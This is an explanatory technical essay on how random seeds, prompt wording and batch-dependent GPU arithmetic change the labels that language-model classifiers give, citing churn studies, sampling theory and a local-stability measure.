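At the end of training, κ was about 0.5 on two sets of multiple-choice science questions. If the models pick each of four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that two runs agree on 62.5% of questions, so churn would be about 37.5%. These models get many questions wrong, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement, so this figure is a poor guide to churn in a model that answers nearly all of them correctly.

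The runs agreed more early in training, with a κ of about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier research finding that language models first rely on how common each word is and later on context. All runs can learn word frequencies from the same text, which may explain the early agreement.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found a similar pattern in next-token probabilities, using KL divergence to compare models trained from different seeds. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then, except for the smaller ones, slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, which gives some reason to expect less variation in frontier models. But the models converged less reliably on rare words than on common ones, and an average over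 all tokens may not show how much models differ on the few tokens that decide a label.

Evidence from somewhat larger models is less reassuring. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight pretraining runs of models with 1.3 billion weights. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Van der Wal and colleagues also mention ten models with 7 billion weights each that Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024, but the checkpoints are not public.

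### Fine-tuning the same model again

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat many times. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) started with the best of eight popular toxicity classifiers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. This classifier is a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. The researchers repeated its fine-tuning 40 times, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 runs whose error was close to that of the published model. They did the same with the second-best classifier, keeping 16 of 20 runs.

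In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned a larger RoBERTa with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) turned records such as loan applications into sentences and fine-tuned the language model T0 on them with 40 seeds. They compared models whose accuracies were within two percentage points.

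| Study and task | Runs compared | Accuracy | Cases with any conflict | Average churn between two runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gomez and colleagues, toxic text, best classifier | 35 | 58–83%, depending on dataset | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| Gomez and colleagues, toxic text, second-best | 16 | 57–67% | 23.9% | 6.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues, does a sentence answer a question? | 5 | 94.5% (standard deviation 0.16 points) | not reported | 3.2% |
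| Zhou and colleagues, yes-or-no questions | 5 | 85.1% (0.24 points) | not reported | 5.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues, does a word keep its meaning? | 5 | 68.4% (2.8 points) | not reported | 20.9% |
| Hamman and colleagues, credit risk, 64 training examples | up to 40 | 71% | 18% | 6% |
| Hamman and colleagues, heart disease, 64 training examples | up to 40 | 78% | 6% | 2% |

(The accuracies for toxic text are those of the published classifiers.) The results for the yes-or-no questions follow the same pattern as those for image networks. Accuracy stayed almost the same, but about one answer in 20 changed.

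Accuracy itself was unstable on some of the tasks that Zhou and colleagues tested. In judging whether one text implies another, accuracy averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Three runs at about 84% and two at about 47% would produce those figures, so some runs may have failed to learn the task, as in Jordan's experiments with BERT-large. A developer would notice such a failure from the model's accuracy on a test set.

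Gomez and colleagues compare the classifiers to judges who flip a coin in 34% of cases, but the comparison fits only the texts on which the runs split almost evenly. Their figures imply that the runs split about 86% to 14%, or roughly 30 to 5, on a typical contested text.

With the second classifier, racist texts received conflicting labels more than twice as often as texts hostile to women or men. The runs also disagreed more about texts that human annotators had labeled differently. But they often gave conflicting labels to texts on which every annotator agreed, so unclear texts explain only part of the disagreement.

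Most of the classifiers' errors did not show up as disagreement between runs. On DynaHate, a dataset of texts that people wrote to mislead such models, the published classifier was wrong about 42% of texts, but two new runs disagreed on only 8.4%. If the new runs were about as accurate as the published classifier, they gave the same wrong label to roughly 38% of the texts. Some of these shared errors may come from the pretrained model.

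More labelled examples did not reliably help either. When Hamman and colleagues increased the number from 64 to 512, the share of cases with conflicting labels fell from 19% to 8% for car evaluations but rose from 6% to 18% for heart disease.

Larger models can vary too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes three fine-tuning runs of a model with 35 billion weights. Accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or the recipe. The researchers estimate they would need about 11 runs of each version to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs by the formula given earlier, though three runs give only a rough estimate. The model's written reasoning stayed in the same language and at nearly the same length across all three seeds, so checking only those features would not have revealed the change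 in accuracy.

The seed can also change tendencies that accuracy does not measure. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports cognitive bias tests on models from three fine-tuning runs on the same instruction data. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher one.

### Equivalent prompts

A developer who does not fine-tune a model still has to choose the wording of the prompt. The instruction can ask whether a comment is "toxic" or whether it is "abusive", and can list "yes" before or after "no". Records also have to be written as text, and researchers have not settled on a best format. Hamman and colleagues describe one format that lists column names and values, and another that writes a sentence for each, such as "The age is 45".

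The instruction stays the same for every case, so its wording is more like a setting of the classifier than like the altered inputs described at the start. If two wordings express the same policy equally well, choosing between them is as arbitrary as choosing a seed, and the choice can determine individual labels in the same way.

A developer can test whether labels depend on the instruction's wording without training a model. They can write ten equivalent instructions, apply each to the same 1,000 comments and count the comments whose labels change. Keeping the wording with the best score has the same drawback as keeping the best seed.

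The prompt must also produce an answer that a program can read. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, one model working in Greek left out the requested answer line 70% of the time, and still 26% of the time after additional training to fix this. A moderation system that treats a missing label as "not toxic" would approve any text for which the model left out that line.

### Why temperature zero does not always repeat an answer

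Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability. The temperature, which divides the model's outputs as in temperature scaling, controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the model will 70% of the time pick a token that has a probability of 0.7. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

In practice it often doesn't. A common explanation is that a GPU's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the rounding of sums. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, this explanation is wrong for the step that computes an answer, because that step typically adds numbers in an order that doesn't depend on which thread finishes first.

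The post attributes the variation to batch size instead. A server processes requests from many users together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. With a large batch, each processor core can compute a whole sum. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results. The two methods group the numbers differently, so rounding can produce slightly different totals. A server that receives exactly the same batch again returns identical answers, but a user cannot control what other people send.

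Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where Feynman's birthplace was given as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in eight.

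The company then replaced the routines that depend on batch size with ones that always group the numbers the same way, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version took about 60% longer than the ordinary software, but the company had put little effort into making it fast.

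Some of the 80 different texts may give the same answer. Both birthplaces, for example, are correct. When a classifier replies with a single word, only one token matters, and rounding can change it only if two labels are almost tied. In Zhang and Chu's test of faster arithmetic, described earlier, a language model changed only about 0.02% of its yes-or-no decisions.

The risk is higher when a model writes out its reasoning before giving a label. Suppose rounding changes one token in 1,000. A one-token answer then changes 0.1% of the time, but a text of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of changing somewhere, and everything after that point may differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, number of GPUs or GPU version can produce significantly different responses, especially in reasoning models. Small rounding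 differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy.

Repeatable arithmetic has the same limit as a fixed training seed, because another fine-tuning run could still give a different label.

### What repeated sampling measures

A developer can also raise the temperature above zero, ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 55 of 100 answers are "toxic", the model has no firm answer. But even if all 100 answers are the same, a model from another training run could still give a different one, because all 100 came from the same weights.

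Let pₛ be the share of answers from training run s that say "toxic", and let p̄ be its average over all runs. Take one answer each from two separately trained models. The probability that they differ splits into two parts:

2p̄(1 − p̄) = average of 2pₛ(1 − pₛ) + 2 × variance of pₛ

The first part is the probability that two answers from the same model differ, averaged over models. Sampling one model many times estimates this probability for that model. The second part comes from differences between training runs, and no number of samples from one model can measure it.

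| Training runs | Two models differ | Two answers from one model differ | Part that sampling one model misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All say "toxic" 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half say it 90% of the time, half 10% | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Half always say it, half never do | 50% | 0% | 50% |

In the last row, a developer who samples one model 1,000 times gets the same label every time, even though half of all training runs would produce a model that gives the opposite label.

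If the label is the model's first token, sampling adds even less, because the share of "toxic" answers approaches the probability the model already computed. Sampling is more useful when the model reasons first, since it shows whether different chains of reasoning lead to the same label.

The formula applies to the higher layers too. Here s is the pretraining run, and pₛ is the share of its fine-tuning runs that produce the label "toxic". Repeatedly fine-tuning one pretrained model misses the variance between pretraining runs, so the 8.3% churn between toxicity classifiers doesn't include it.

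### Whether confidence helps

Hamman and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned model's confidence score predicts which labels would change with another seed. They first fine-tuned a language model with different seeds on points in a plane, so that they could draw the boundary between the two classes. The models assigned the wrong class to scattered patches of the plane, even in areas where a model should have been confident, and the patches moved unpredictably from seed to seed.

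They therefore proposed a measure called local stability. The developer makes k slightly altered copies x₁ to xₖ of the numbers that represent a case x inside the model, and computes the probability f of the predicted class for each:

S = average of f(xᵢ) − average of |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

Suppose the model gives x a probability of 0.9, and gives half of the copies 0.9 and the other half 0.5. The average is 0.7 and the average difference is 0.2, so S is 0.5. The high confidence here depends on small details of the input. If all the copies got 0.9, S would be 0.9.

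With 128 training examples, the rank correlation between confidence and whether any of the 40 fine-tuned models disagreed about a case ranged from 0.54 to 0.88 across the six datasets. For local stability, the range was 0.54 to 0.97, and it did better than confidence on five of the six. Computing local stability requires 30 altered copies of each case but no further training. On income data, this took about 24 minutes, including training one model, compared with more than nine hours to train and run 100 models.

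Confidence is therefore informative about whether a label will change between seeds, as it was for the chemistry networks, but some high-confidence labels still changed. Hamman and colleagues also prove that a case with high local stability will probably keep its label in other fine-tuned models. The proof assumes that those models give similar probabilities, on average, to inputs near the case, which a developer with only one model cannot check.

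These experiments used class probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. A user can instead prompt the model to state its confidence in text, and it may answer 95%. Like a class probability, that number comes from one set of weights, and another fine-tuned model could state 95% for the opposite label, even if both models' stated confidences are calibrated.

Comparing several fine-tuned models gives more direct evidence. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) use a score to decide which cases to send to a human expert. The score combines how clearly an ensemble favours one label with how much each member's output changes when the input changes slightly. In tests on text and tabular data, far fewer wrong labels went unreviewed than when they checked a single model, and the number of cases sent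 to experts rose only moderately.

A company that only sends prompts to a frontier model cannot make this comparison, because it has no second training run to query. Checking whether another developer's model gives the same label would not show whether the first model's answer depended on its seed, because the two models will also differ in data, design and size.
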